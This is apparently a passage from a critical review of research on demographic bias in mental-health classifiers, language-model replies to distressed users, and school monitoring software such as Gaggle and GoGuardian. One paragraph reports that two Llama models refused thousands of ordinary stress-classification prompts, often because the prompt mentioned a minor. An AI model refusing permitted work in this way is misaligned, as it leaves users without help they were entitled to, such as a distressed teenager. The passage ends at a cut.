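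Training the model on Black participants did not help it predict depression in Black participants. This is strong evidence that underrepresentation isn't the only problem, at least with a dataset of this size. But 434 people is a small sample for a model with thousands of inputs, and a much larger sample of Black participants might reveal markers of depression that this one could not.

The pronoun result was clearer than the one from Twitter. The more depressed White participants were, the more often they used words like "I" and "me". Among Black participants, the use of these words did not change with severity. Their use varied about as much from person to person as White participants' use did, so a lack of variation doesn't explain the difference. Black participants also used "I" more overall, so a classifier that treats frequent "I" as a sign of depression would tend to overestimate depression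 in Black writers who aren't depressed.

Rai and colleagues also examined 23 topics that expressed negative emotion and were related to depression in the full sample. Five of them, including worthlessness, self-criticism and feeling like an outsider, were related to depression only among White participants. For the other 18, they found no significant difference between the races.

Two aspects of the study's design could also explain the result. First, the PHQ-9 may measure depression less accurately in Black people, though the researchers cite two studies in which it worked similarly across racial groups. Second, the groups may have differed in something besides race. Rai and colleagues write that their matched design rules out other variables, but they matched participants only on age and gender, so income and education remain possible influences.

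### Do public posts hide private distress?

The most direct challenge to this study is a letter to the same journal, *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* (De Freitas, 2024). De Freitas argues that the results may reflect the setting more than the people, because Facebook posts are highly public and many people avoid disclosing mental illness where others will judge them. Because depression in Black people can be linked to prejudice and racism, De Freitas expects them to save such disclosures for more private settings, such as text messages, therapy or conversations with a chatbot.

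De Freitas makes two further points that explain less of the racial gap. Short posts do give a model little context, as De Freitas says, but the median post was 10 words long for Black participants and 11 for White ones, so length can't explain why the models worked for only one group. De Freitas also notes that BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, and that newer models have probably been trained on more text by Black writers. But the racial gap appeared with and without BERT, and Rai and colleagues' best models didn't use it.

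The letter also describes the original paper's main explanation as the possibility that depression does not show in Black people's language. Rai and colleagues do raise that possibility, but they also suggest that other markers may exist, such as tone or speech rate. And they cite reports that depressed people hold back negative emotions in communities that stigmatize mental illness, which is close to De Freitas's argument.

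That argument is plausible but untested, because De Freitas offers no data on what Black users write in private. If it is right, it would matter most for chatbots and therapy apps, where a classifier might do better than the Facebook results suggest. A platform that scans public posts would still miss depressed Black users.

### Clinical interviews

The closest available test in a more private setting is Junias and colleagues' study of clinical interviews. They compared Mental-RoBERTa, which they trained on the transcripts, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model given one labelled example in the prompt. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy before any attempt to reduce bias. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, so guessing would score 0.50.

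| Group | Mental-RoBERTa | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Hispanic | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| White | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Men | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Women | 0.73 | 0.79 |

GPT-4o-mini did best on African American participants, the opposite of the Facebook result. We would expect this from De Freitas's argument, both because people speak more openly in an interview and because the model is newer. But only nine of the African American participants were depressed, so this is only slight support for the argument. The paper reports statistically significant differences between racial groups, but its test compares 20 repeated runs on the same people, so it can't show that the gaps would hold for other people.

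For Hispanic participants, Mental-RoBERTa performed exactly at chance because it detected none of the three who were depressed. When the researchers tested it on one of these three, its training data included at most the other two. GPT-4o-mini did not depend on these training data and scored much higher, which suggests that the shortage of examples caused much of Mental-RoBERTa's poor performance for this group.

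Both models missed a larger share of depressed men than of depressed women. Mental-RoBERTa missed 61% of the men and 47% of the women, while GPT-4o-mini missed 26% and 19%. Junias and colleagues describe GPT-4o-mini's gap as statistically significant, although their table gives p = 0.07.

GPT-4o-mini missed depression more often in men than in women, and it also wrongly flagged men more often. The published averages imply that it flagged about 36% of the men who weren't depressed, compared with 23% of the women who weren't. The gap in missed cases was smaller. The published fairness score makes the model look nearly fair because it compares only true positive rates between genders, which leaves out false positives.

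### Men and women on Reddit

Women were harder to classify than men in a Reddit study by Sherman, Harrigian and colleagues (2021), *Towards Understanding the Role of Gender in Deploying Social Media-Based Mental Health*. They collected posts from 2019 by people who had labelled themselves male or female in r/AskMen and r/AskWomen. They counted anyone who had also posted in r/depression as depressed, then removed the r/depression posts so that the models couldn't use them. This gave them 721 depressed men and 613 depressed women, with slightly more controls of each gender.

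Sherman and colleagues trained one model only on men and another only on women, then tested both models on both genders. Both scored higher on men, even the one trained only on women. One scored 0.770 on men and 0.702 on women, and the other scored 0.758 on men and 0.707 on women. They also report that the models tended to label too many women as depressed.

The gap could be smaller than it looks. The test sets had only about 300 men and 265 women, and with groups of that size, chance could produce a difference of five to seven percentage points in a measure such as accuracy. The labels may also be less accurate for women. If women more often post in r/depression on behalf of a friend or relative, more of the women labeled depressed would be healthy.

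The two models gave opposite weights to some of the same words. In the model for men, "gay" and "my husband" were strong signs of not being depressed. In the model for women, "gay" and "my wife" were signs of depression. "My mum" pointed toward depression for men and away from it for women, and "my son" did the reverse. A simple classifier for both genders would have to give "gay" a single weight, which would be wrong for at least one gender.

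The word "Jews" strongly predicted depression in both models. Sherman and colleagues suggest this may be because depressed Jewish users often discuss their identity or because antisemitic users are more likely to be depressed. The same score would mean very different things in these two cases, and a classifier based on word counts can't distinguish between them.

The researchers wanted to know whether gender is a confounder, meaning that it affects both how people write and how likely the model is to call them depressed. They concluded that they couldn't tell from their data, because a proper test would require changing someone's gender and keeping everything else the same. They suggest approximating this by replacing a user's features with those of a typical man or woman and checking whether the prediction changes, though this wouldn't measure how gender affects the writing itself.

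### Anorexia in men and women

Women can be harder to classify even when they make up most of the positive cases. Solans Noguero and colleagues studied Spanish-language tweets from 177 people with signs of anorexia, 127 of them women, and 326 controls, about half of them women. Five clinicians labelled the users based on their tweets, and a separate model inferred gender from names, profiles and pictures. Some controls had used anorexia-related words without showing signs of the illness.

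The researchers tried several common types of classifier, and all were less accurate for women. Most had a false negative rate about twice as high for women as for men. Training a separate classifier for each gender widened the gap, so women benefited from having men in the training data.

It is unclear how much higher the error rates were for women, partly because the published figures conflict. The abstract gives false negative rates (the share of cases missed) of 8.2% for women and 0.5% for men, while the results table gives 13.6% and 1.2% for the logistic regression classifier. The table's figures for men are also inconsistent with each other if "positive" means anorexia. With 50 ill men and 169 healthy ones, a false negative rate of 1.2% and the reported F1 of 0.968 imply an accuracy of about 98.5%, but the table gives 94.8%.

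The numbers for both genders fit if the calculation treated healthy users as the positive class. In that case, the classifier wrongly flagged 13.6% of healthy women and 1.2% of healthy men, and missed roughly 30% of the women with anorexia and 18% of the men. Women fare worse on either reading, but on this one it would be wrong to conclude that the classifier catches nearly every man with anorexia.

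Solans Noguero and colleagues suggest that women talk about dieting and their bodies whether or not they are ill, while men rarely do unless they are ill. Words about food and weight would then distinguish ill men from healthy men much better than ill women from healthy women. Four of the five clinicians also agreed with the final human labels more often for men than for women, and pairs of clinicians agreed with each other slightly more about men (0.84, against 0.81 for women). But in consultations, anorexia tends to be harder to diagnose in men, so some of the gap comes from judging people by their tweets, which the clinicians also had to do.

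### Which gaps recur?

No group does worse in every dataset, and sometimes the answer changes with the model.

| Data | What the model predicts | Groups with the worst results |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter (CLPsych) | Depression | Women of color |
| Twitter (Multitask) | Depression | Men of color |
| Facebook | Depression severity | Black participants |
| Interviews, Mental-RoBERTa | Depression | Hispanic participants, and men |
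| Interviews, GPT-4o-mini | Depression | White participants, and men |
| Reddit | Posting in r/depression | Women |
| Twitter in Spanish | Anorexia | Women |

The gender gap reverses between the interviews and social media, so a developer can't assume that a classifier that misses more men in one setting will also do so in another. The racial gap on Facebook is the best established of these results, because participants reported their own race and depression and the sample was large enough to rule out chance. No other study in the table tests this gap under similar conditions. The Twitter results agree only in part, and the interviews include too few depressed African American and Hispanic participants to confirm or refute it.

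The finding that first-person pronouns do not mark depression in some groups has more support. It held for Black participants on Facebook and for some groups of color on Twitter, with different methods of measuring depression. It may be specific to depression, because the use of "I" was the most useful feature for both men and women in the anorexia data.

The most common finding is that a group's share of the training data doesn't determine how well a classifier works for that group. Performance gaps between groups remained on Twitter when the groups were the same size, on Facebook when the model was trained only on data from Black participants, on Reddit when it was trained only on data from women, and in the anorexia data, where women were 72% of the positive cases. Recruiting more people from an underrepresented group will probably improve results for that group, but developers still need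 to test whether the signs of illness in their data mean the same thing for it.

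## Does stating an identity change how a model reads the same post?

Groups of authors differ in more than identity, so a gap in accuracy between them is hard to explain. Counterfactual tests avoid this problem because they change only the stated identity. The most informative is the one Goel and colleagues published in November 2026. Earlier tests reported larger effects that are harder to interpret.

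### Sixty descriptions of the same author

In 2024, Wang and colleagues took texts from eight datasets and paired each text with 60 descriptions of its writer: two genders, five races, five religions, 15 nationalities, five sexual orientations, four age groups and 24 combinations, such as "Muslim Saudi Arabian male". Ten language models received the description in the instruction. Four BERT-type classifiers, which don't take instructions, received it as a phrase added to the text.

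The texts were therefore the same for every group, and any difference in error rates between groups came from the description. Wang and colleagues summarized these differences in an equalized-odds score, where 0 means the description made no difference. The table shows the scores of six of the models on the dataset that gives each Reddit user one of five suicide-risk labels.

| Model | F1 (%) | Equalized-odds score (%) |
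|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.6 | 25.8 |
| MentalRoBERTa | 32.7 | 20.4 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 28.6 | 19.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 26.9 | 34.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 26.3 | 29.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 25.1 | 16.8 |

Gemma-7B has the best equalized odds score here, and the much smaller TinyLlama scores better than GPT-4. Equalized odds compares error rates between groups but doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that labels every post "ideation" has identical error rates in all 60 groups and gets a perfect score of 0. A weak classifier can look fair simply because its output hardly depends on its input.

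A weak classifier can also look more biased than it is. If a model is close to guessing between "ideation" and "behavior", almost any change to the prompt may change its answer. Wang and colleagues had no baseline for how much rewording alone changes predictions, so a score of 25.8 could reflect bias, instability or both.

Some of the scores are also puzzlingly high. Wang and colleagues describe the score as based on the standard deviation of true positive and false positive rates across groups, averaged over all the social factors. On a dataset of posts about stress, Gemma-2B and Phi-3-mini both scored exactly 50.0. That is about the maximum for a standard deviation of rates, and it would mean each model flagged nearly every post for half of the groups and almost none for the other half. A short description is unlikely to have that effect, so the score may not measure quite what the paper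 describes.

The score also doesn't show whether a model predicts problems more or less often for a particular group. Wang and colleagues write that models predicted mental-health problems more often for women, Black people, Muslims and LGBTQ people, but they support this with one sample post per group and no rates. The sample for Muslims concerns the stress of combining religious practice with work, so religion is part of the situation it describes. Wang and colleagues also state that they used no datasets on severity, although the five suicide-risk labels run roughly from lower to higher risk. F1 and equalized odds treat these labels as unordered categories.

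In a second round, Wang and colleagues gave four of the models three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. Some of these examples used the poster's identity to judge the post, which is the habit the study was meant to detect. In one, the reasoning is that a post shows no stress partly because, for "a Buddhist Chinese female", a "cultural emphasis on harmony may contribute to positive interpersonal interactions". GPT-4's score for suicide risk changed little, from 25.8 to 24.4, but the second round can't show how models treat identity without such examples.

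The paper concludes that larger language models tend to be less biased. This is roughly true of the average over all eight datasets, but not of suicide risk, where GPT-4 scored worse than several much smaller models.

### What HALF measured

In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on nine uses of AI, from medicine to film recommendations. For mental health, they reused two of Wang and colleagues' datasets, CAMS and SAD. They had a language model remove any signs of identity from each text, then made 18 versions of it by combining two genders, three origins (Western, Arab and Asian) and three age groups (minor, adult and senior).

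An appendix to their paper misdescribes the CAMS and SAD datasets. It presents CAMS as posts labelled with eight suicide risk factors, such as hopelessness, but in *CAMS*, Garg, Saxena and colleagues (2022) labelled Reddit posts with the cause of the writer's distress: bias or abuse, jobs and careers, medication, relationships, alienation, or no reason. It presents SAD as a test of detecting suicide disclosures, but in *SAD*, Mauriello, Simon and colleagues collected 6,850 short sentences about everyday stress, such as not knowing what to cook for dinner, and sorted them into nine categories, including work, school and family issues.

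Wang and colleagues describe both datasets correctly. Mekky and colleagues also prompted models in line with the original papers, for the most likely cause in CAMS and the relevant stressors in SAD. The mistake is therefore in the description, not the experiment, but it affects how to interpret the results. HALF tested whether a description of the author affects how well a model identifies the source of distress. It did not test suicide detection or severity.

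The table shows macro-F1 for prompts without a description and the change when one was added. The CAMS ranges cover all eight attributes.

| Model | CAMS: no description | CAMS: change | SAD: no description | SAD: change for adults | SAD: change for minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 40.8 | +0.5 to +1.3 | 67.3 | −0.4 | −2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.5 | −2.8 to −1.7 | 64.6 | 0.0 | −1.4 |
| o4-mini | 44.9 | 0.0 to +0.4 | 63.1 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
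| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.3 | −0.8 to +0.4 | 63.9 | −0.6 | −2.9 |
| Llama 3B | 36.6 | −0.6 to +2.2 | 60.5 | −1.9 | −35.5 |
| Llama 8B | 35.4 | 0.0 to +2.3 | 59.8 | −6.5 | −34.7 |

Except in the two Llama models, the changes are small, and most depend little on which group the prompt names. On CAMS, adding any description of the writer seems to have lowered GPT-4.1's score. The score fell by 2.4 points when the prompt described a man and 2.3 when it described a woman. It fell by 2.2 for Western, 2.3 for Arab and 2.5 for Asian writers.

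Age mattered more, and all eight models in the study got their lowest SAD scores for minors. Some of this effect may be reasonable, because a sentence about a deadline probably refers to school if the writer is 15 and to work if the writer is 40. A model that uses age this way will sometimes disagree with labels from people who didn't know the writer's age.

The two Llama models' scores collapsed for a different reason. Llama 3B refused more than 6,200 of the SAD prompts and Llama 8B more than 9,900, often because the prompt mentioned a minor, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer. Mekky and colleagues attribute this to safety filtering rather than demographic bias, but a tool that refuses to answer misses a distressed teenager in either case. Age was probably not the only trigger, because Llama 8B lost 16.6 points for Arab writers and 11.0 for Western writers, and both figures average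 over the same ages and genders.

HALF also converts these changes into a fairness score from 0 to 1, and on CAMS GPT-4.1 gets only 0.10, which the paper classes as poor. The formula is

s = 1 / (1 + e^z),

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a model's average change exceeds the mean for all eight models. GPT-4.1's average change was about 2.4 points and the mean was about 0.9, which gives a z of roughly 2.2 and a score of 0.10. If every change had been a hundred times smaller, the scores would have been exactly the same. The score ranks models against one another, so it can't show whether any of them has a serious bias.

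Researchers could have used both datasets to measure something more useful than an F1 score, which doesn't show whether naming an identity changes a model's predictions. Mauriello and colleagues had crowd workers rate how stressful each SAD sentence was, so researchers could have checked whether naming an identity raises predicted severity. With CAMS, they could have checked whether it makes a model more likely to choose "bias or abuse" as the cause.

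### The same concern, a different explanation

Goel and colleagues examined how models explain distress by analyzing their replies to three sets of posts. One set contains 654 posts from r/SuicideWatch that express suicidal thoughts or behavior. Another has 153 Reddit posts about loneliness or feeling unloved, without any sign of suicidal thinking, and the third has 500 social media posts about self-harm. The researchers left out posts that already mentioned an identity such as race or sexual orientation. They then put one short sentence at the start of each post, giving 16 versions:

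- Nine state a marginalized identity: gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled or immigrant.
- Four state a majority identity: straight, cisgender, White or Christian.
- Two state an occupation: student or teacher.
- One is the original post with nothing added.

The occupations are a useful control that Wang and colleagues and Mekky and colleagues lacked, because they show whether any personal statement has the same effect. Of the six models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3.8-Flash are commercial, while Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, Phi-4-mini and the medical model MedGemma-1.5-4B have public weights. None is the largest model its maker offers. The results below are from models instructed only to be helpful and empathetic. Most of the effect disappeared under stricter guidelines developed with a clinician.

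Another language model, GPT-5-nano, was used to classify whether each reply explicitly recognized the writer's suicide risk. The rates ranged from 50% for Phi-4-mini to 96–98% for Gemini-3.8-Flash. Within each model, the rates for marginalized and majority identities differed by less than 2 percentage points, as did the rates of including a crisis resource such as a hotline number. Recognition of suicide risk therefore depended far more on the model than on whether the stated identity was marginalized or majority.

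Averages over nine identities could hide a problem with one of them. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, failed to engage with 14.2% of the suicidal posts when nothing was added, 17.6% when they began "I'm White.", 17.4% when they began "I'm Muslim." and 9.8% when they began "I'm Christian." The gap between the Muslim and Christian versions may not reflect religious bias, because the low figure for Christians is the unusual one, and a few unusual figures are likely to occur by chance among 96 combinations of model and version.

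The replies differed more in how they explained the distress. In one post, which the researchers paraphrase, the writer had lied to a therapist about suicidal thoughts, was struggling not to self-harm after surgery, and was worried about rent and a relationship. When the post began "I'm White.", the model's reply mentioned "the added stress of financial worries". When it began "I'm an immigrant.", the corresponding sentence in the model's reply mentioned "the added stress of your immigration status" and left out the worry about rent. The writer had said nothing else about immigration status.

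Goel and colleagues call it distress attribution when a model's reply suggests that the identity is a cause of the distress but the post does not. Two models did this much more often than the others.

| Model | Suicidal posts: marginalized | Suicidal posts: majority | Self-harm posts: marginalized | Self-harm posts: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 4.6% | 0.5% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
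| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.8% | 0.5% | 8.9% | 0.2% |

GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma and Llama showed smaller gaps in the same direction, of 0.3 to 1.5 points. Phi-4-mini almost never linked distress to identity, but it also recognized suicide risk least often, so its low rate does not show that it is a better model overall.

The effect depended heavily on the identity. When posts began "I'm an immigrant.", Gemini-3.8-Flash attributed the distress to being an immigrant in 14% of replies to suicidal posts and 34% of replies to self-harm posts. The next table averages over all six models, and its last column shows how often replies to the suicidal posts offered a resource for the stated group, such as a helpline for trans people.

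| Stated identity | Attribution: suicidal posts | Attribution: loneliness posts | Attribution: self-harm posts | Specific resource offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | 5.1% | 14.3% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Trans | 3.5% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 19.0% |
| Black | 2.1% | 6.6% | 3.0% | 8.3% |
| Gay | 1.6% | 4.5% | 3.1% | 18.9% |
| Disabled | 1.4% | 7.0% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Muslim | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 8.7% |
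| White | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Student | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Immigrants were the most likely to have their distress attributed to their identity and among the least likely to get help specific to it. The pattern for Muslims was the reverse. The models also attributed distress to identity more often when replying to posts about loneliness than to suicidal posts. Perhaps replies to suicidal writers focus on safety and leave less room for speculation. If so, tests that use only high-risk posts will underestimate how often models attribute ordinary distress to identity.

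The models did not treat every opening self-description as a clue to the writer's distress. When a post opened with "I'm a student.", at most 0.5% of replies linked the distress to being a student, even though that is a common source of stress. People usually mention things for a reason, so a human reader might also infer from "I'm an immigrant." that being an immigrant matters. But "I'm a student." is just as abrupt, so that reasoning alone does not explain the models' replies.

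This bias affects how the model explains the post, not how severe it rates it. Both versions of the example post could get the same risk score, even though the model read one writer's money problem as an immigration problem. A chatbot that relies on that reading may give advice about the wrong problem, and a writer who feels misunderstood may stop talking to it. A summary sent to a human counsellor could contain the same mistake.

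An explanation that the post doesn't support is a problem even if it is true, because the model has no evidence about this writer and presents a guess as something the writer said. Still, immigration status may well add to this writer's stress, and minority stress affects many people in the groups that Goel and colleagues studied. Some writers might also feel understood when a model makes the connection.

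Goel and colleagues cite another 2026 study, of LGBTQIA+ disclosures, with similar results. The models' replies were about as complete and supportive with a disclosure as without one, but they contained more unsupported assumptions. Older audits had found worse support for marginalized users, and Goel and colleagues suggest that safety training may have reduced that gap. It may have, but the audits used different models, posts and measures, so the comparison can't establish a trend.

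### How far to trust the automated judge

GPT-5-nano judged about 250,000 replies, and one of the researchers checked 50 of its decisions about identity. The researcher confirmed 24 of the 25 attributions that GPT-5-nano had flagged, so the flagged cases are mostly real. The researcher found no attributions in 25 unflagged replies, but with a sample that small, up to about 11% of unflagged replies could still contain one. Even if only 5% did, Gemini-3.8-Flash's true rate for marginalized identities on the suicidal posts would be about 9% rather than the measured 4.6%.

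The judge also flagged some replies to posts with no stated identity. These flags were errors, because there was nothing to attribute. The error rate was 1.7% for Gemini's replies to the suicidal posts. Gemini's rates of 1.8% for bisexual writers and 1.1% for Muslim writers are too close to that to mean much, but its rates of 14.4% for immigrants, 6.9% for trans writers and 5.2% for Black writers are well above it.

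The judge's input included the stated identity, so it may have flagged attributions more readily when that identity was marginalized. Checking the flagged replies can't rule this out, because any missed attributions to being White or straight would be in the unflagged replies. A better check would have people read replies from every group without knowing the judge's decisions.

Goel and colleagues do not report having people check the judgments about suicide risk. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to shrink any real difference between groups, so the gap of less than 2 points could be a slight underestimate.

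Even so, this is much firmer evidence than some automated audits provide. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues used a model to look for stereotypes in explanations of medical exam answers. It raised 3,128 flags, 1,932 of them in a catch-all "Other" category, and no person checked any of the flags.

### Stated and implied gender

The tests described so far state the identity outright, but people also reveal it indirectly, such as through a name or a mention of a husband. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) compared how stated and implied gender affect GPT-4o's responses to symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

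Unlike the others, their test asked the model to match a gender to a symptom. They gave the model a first-person sentence about a symptom, based on Reddit posts, and had it pick the best match from three options. The options were "women", "men" and the irrelevant word "basketball" for stated gender, and a male name, a female name and "basketball" for implied gender. The model chose a gendered option about 90% of the time. The table shows the female share of those choices next to the researchers' benchmark, the share of women among 2,110 adults with ADHD at Dutch clinics.

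| Type of ADHD | Women in the clinics | Chose "women" over "men" | Chose the female name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattentive | 59% | 80% | 39% |
| Hyperactive-impulsive | 73% | 72% | About 60% |
| Combined | 61% | 93% | 61% |

(The paper gives no separate figure for female names with hyperactive-impulsive symptoms. The 60% follows from the overall share of 49%, if both types of symptom produced similar numbers of valid answers.)

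The same symptoms thus appeared strongly female when the options were "women" and "men", and much less so when they were names. Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that explicit gender words may activate training against bias, which overcorrects toward women. A simpler explanation is the order of the options. The prompts always listed "women" before "men", but the male name before the female one. A preference for the first option would raise the female share in one condition and lower it in the other, and all three rows differ in that direction. Order is probably not the whole explanation, since the gaps range from about 12 to 42 percentage points, but the study can't separate it from the effect of stating gender.

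The benchmark is also disputable. Women made up 61% of the patients at the Dutch clinics, but other studies typically find between 1.6 and 2 males with ADHD for every female. By those figures, even the 61% for names in the combined type would be too high. The 73% for the hyperactive-impulsive type is based on only 44 patients.

A model that links a symptom to women will not necessarily diagnose women with ADHD more often, so the study provides little evidence about errors in diagnosis. It is more useful as a reminder that a test result for "I'm a woman" may not hold for a user called Olivia.

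### Does severity shift, and by how much?

In the small and mid-sized models that Goel and colleagues tested, stating a marginalized instead of a majority identity appears to change the recognition of suicide risk by less than 2 percentage points, with no consistent direction. This is good evidence against a large drop in recognition for marginalized writers.

This result is much weaker evidence that stating an identity doesn't raise severity scores. The researchers report recognition only for posts that express suicidal thoughts, where the right answer is always yes. A model that already recognizes 97% of these posts can hardly recognize more, and a yes-or-no measure would not register a move from "ideation" to "attempt". False alarms would show up in posts like the 153 about loneliness, but for those the researchers report how models explained the distress, not whether they wrongly flagged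 a suicide risk. Wang and colleagues' sample posts suggest that models infer more illness from posts by marginalized writers, and Keough's simulated transgender patients scored several points higher on depression than cisgender ones. Neither result shows how much a graded severity score for a real post would change.

A direct test would be simple. Researchers could take posts that psychiatrists have rated at each of the four levels in Krishnan and colleagues' scheme, add the same 16 openings, and record how much the predicted level rises or falls. They could then compare those changes with the changes caused by harmless rewording.

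Even that test would use inserted sentences, which differ from the way people disclose an identity in their own posts. If someone writes "I came out last month and my dad hasn't called since", the identity is part of what happened, and a model that ignored it would misread the post. Goel and colleagues removed every post in which the writer mentioned such an identity, so their results apply to cases where the identity has no stated connection with the problem. In real posts the connection is sometimes explicit, sometimes absent and often unclear, so attributing the problem to the identity may be right even where the same attribution would be wrong in an edited post.

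Inserted sentences could overstate or understate the effect of a disclosure. A disclosure in the first sentence of a post is prominent, and a passing mention in the middle of 400 words might affect the reply less. But a real disclosure often comes with other signs of the same identity, such as a partner's gender, a community or a way of speaking, and their effects could add up. Single-message tests also don't cover chatbot conversations in which the disclosure comes many messages before the distress.

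Researchers could test models in conditions closer to real use by collecting posts in which people mention an identity in passing, deleting the mention, and checking whether the predicted severity changes. The version with the disclosure would be in the writer's own words, and clinicians could judge which mentions were relevant to the writer's risk before anyone ran the model.

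## What has happened when such systems monitored real people?

Researchers usually test mental-health classifiers on old posts, where a wrong prediction has no consequences for the writer, but in many American schools a wrong prediction can lead to a phone call to the writer's parents. Companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian sell schools software that scans students' writing or browsing for signs of self-harm, violence and sexual content. Bryan and Lurye (2025) report in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* that Gaggle monitors roughly 6 million students in about 1,500 school districts. Journalists and campaigners have obtained thousands of alerts and flagged documents through public-records requests, which makes this the best documented use of such systems on real people.

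### How a sentence becomes an alert

Gaggle (2021) described its process in a letter to three US senators:

1. The software collects emails, documents, chats and calendar entries from students' school accounts.
2. It checks them against a list of keywords and runs machine-learning models on them.
3. A reviewer reads each flagged item in context and dismisses false alarms.
4. A second reviewer examines the rest, assigns each item a category and decides how urgent it is.
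5. Gaggle emails the school about concerning items and phones about immediate threats. If nobody answers after three attempts and a child's life seems to be in danger, it asks the police to check on the child.

Gaggle collected more than 10 billion student items in the 2020–21 school year but sent schools only 360,000 alerts, according to The 74's *What Minneapolis Public Schools learned from six months of monitoring student communications* (2021).

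The alerts have their own severity labels. In *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497* (Budington), a public-records exchange with the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, the district explains the two most important. "Questionable content" includes references to suicide without evidence of an imminent threat, while "possible student situation" means an imminent threat to the student or someone else.

Gaggle trains its models on about 45 million items that its reviewers have labelled "concerning" or "not relevant", and tests them on another 25 million labelled the same way. The labels are content moderators' judgments, not clinical assessments, so the models can learn the moderators' biases and still score well on the test. In 2019, the first-level reviewers were contract workers earning about $10 an hour, and BuzzFeed News' *Revealed* found that the job required no experience in counselling or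 adolescent health.

GoGuardian's main product monitors the web pages that students visit. Maass, Barnett and Kelley describe three kinds of alert in *GoGuardian*, a study for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The simplest matches keywords anywhere in a page's source code, including text that the student can't see. A model triggers the second kind, "Smart Alerts", when it is at least 50% confident that a page is explicit. The third kind comes from Beacon, a separate product that detects signs of suicide and self-harm and sorts students' online behavior into phases such as "suicide research", "suicide ideation" and "active planning".

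Only two districts gave the EFF any Beacon alerts. One supplied about two dozen, all labelled "active planning". Most followed searches plainly about suicide, but one student had looked up the crossword clue "Western necktie" on a site that offered "noose" as an answer. The district may have received alerts only for the most serious phase, so these records don't show how well Beacon distinguishes between phases.

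### "Gay" and "lesbian" as flagged words

The documents that BuzzFeed News obtained from 17 districts in 2019 show that Gaggle's word list included "gay", "lesbian" and "queer" alongside phrases like "kill myself". Minneapolis began using the software in 2020, a week after the pandemic closed its schools, and received nearly 1,300 alerts in six months. About 38% concerned sexual content, 30% suicide or self-harm and 18% violence, while profanity triggered about a fifth. (The shares add up to more than 100%, so some alerts probably fell into more than one category.)

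Bell (2021) reports in *Minneapolis Schools’ ‘Gaggle’ Software On Kids’ Devices Reports ‘Gay’, ‘LGBTQ’ Users* that about three dozen of the Minneapolis records, or 3%, involved terms for LGBTQ identities. The identity term may not have been the only trigger in each case.

Accounts conflict on why Gaggle flagged these words. The company said it needed them because LGBTQ young people are more likely to consider suicide, and that they could also help prevent bullying, as Keierleber (2022) reports in *Trevor Project to Refund Donation From Student Surveillance Company*. But Bell quotes Teeth Logsdon-Wallace, a transgender student in Minneapolis, as saying "gay" was on the list to stop students from looking at pornography. Privacy International, summarizing news coverage of the Minneapolis records, also says the software flagged LGBTQ content as "pornographic". The 74's breakdown gives examples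 of keywords for self-harm ("want to die") and violence ("Glock"), but no identity terms in any category.

Gaggle says a keyword match only sends a text to the reviewers, and the second reviewer chooses the category after reading it. An essay containing "gay" could therefore end up under self-harm, bullying or sexual content. The words on the list may never have had a single category, and this evidence doesn't establish one. Gaggle's account is the best evidence of why the words were on the list, although the company was also defending itself against criticism. The pornography explanation comes from a student and a second-hand summary.

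If Gaggle listed "gay" as a cue for self-harm, it treated an identity term as evidence of suicide risk. If it listed the word as a cue for sexual content, the error was closer to that of the toxicity classifier that gave "I am a gay man" a high score. In either case, Gaggle put the words on the list itself, so no model had to learn the association from data.

GoGuardian flagged every page containing "lesbian". The company told the EFF that its current keywords relate to "explicit and harmful content". Its Smart Alerts also labelled one student's visit to an "am I gay" quiz as "explicit".

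### The companies' defence

In its letter to the senators, Gaggle argued that its algorithm could not single out any group because it reviewed anonymous content. It added that in 12 years it had received no complaints that its monitoring had led to discrimination. It wrote that, without demographic data, the most effective remedy was training reviewers to recognize unintended bias.

Anonymity keeps a model from using a student's file, but the model can still use an identity the student discloses in the text, such as "I'm gay." A company can also run a counterfactual test without demographic data. Gaggle could have put "I'm gay" and "I'm straight" into the same thousand essays and counted how many of each version its software flagged and its reviewers forwarded. The absence of complaints is also weak evidence that the software was unbiased, because many students didn't know they were being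 monitored.

GoGuardian told the EFF that its list had contained no LGBTQ terms since a review in late 2022, and Gaggle removed its own LGBTQ terms in early 2023. In *Gaggle Drops LGBTQ Keywords from Student Surveillance Tool Following Bias Concerns*, Downes quotes a report that Gaggle cited "greater acceptance of queer kids in schools", whereas its earlier argument had been about suicide risk. Gaggle doesn't appear to have published how many students in crisis it had found through these terms, so nobody outside the company can tell whether removing the terms caused it to miss anyone.

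GoGuardian still flagged pages about LGBTQ topics after the words were removed. Maass and colleagues requested new records and found that in one Texas district, between mid-February and mid-March 2023, the software flagged more than 75 websites with a term such as "transgender" or "gay" in the address. The triggers were mostly words like "sex" and "sexual", which are hard to avoid on a page about sexual orientation. One flagged page was an academic paper on family rejection and suicide attempts among transgender adults. The "am I gay" quiz also kept triggering alerts, partly because its source code contained the Finnish word "testi".

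These examples show that other words can take the place of a deleted identity term, as they did in the medical records that Minot and colleagues studied. They don't show how large the bias is, which would require comparing the share of all LGBTQ pages that the software flagged with the share of comparable pages on other subjects. The EFF's finding that 85% of 43 flagged songs in a California district were by Black artists has the same limitation, since the EFF doesn't report what share of all the songs students played were by Black artists.

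### Two-thirds of alerts in Lawrence

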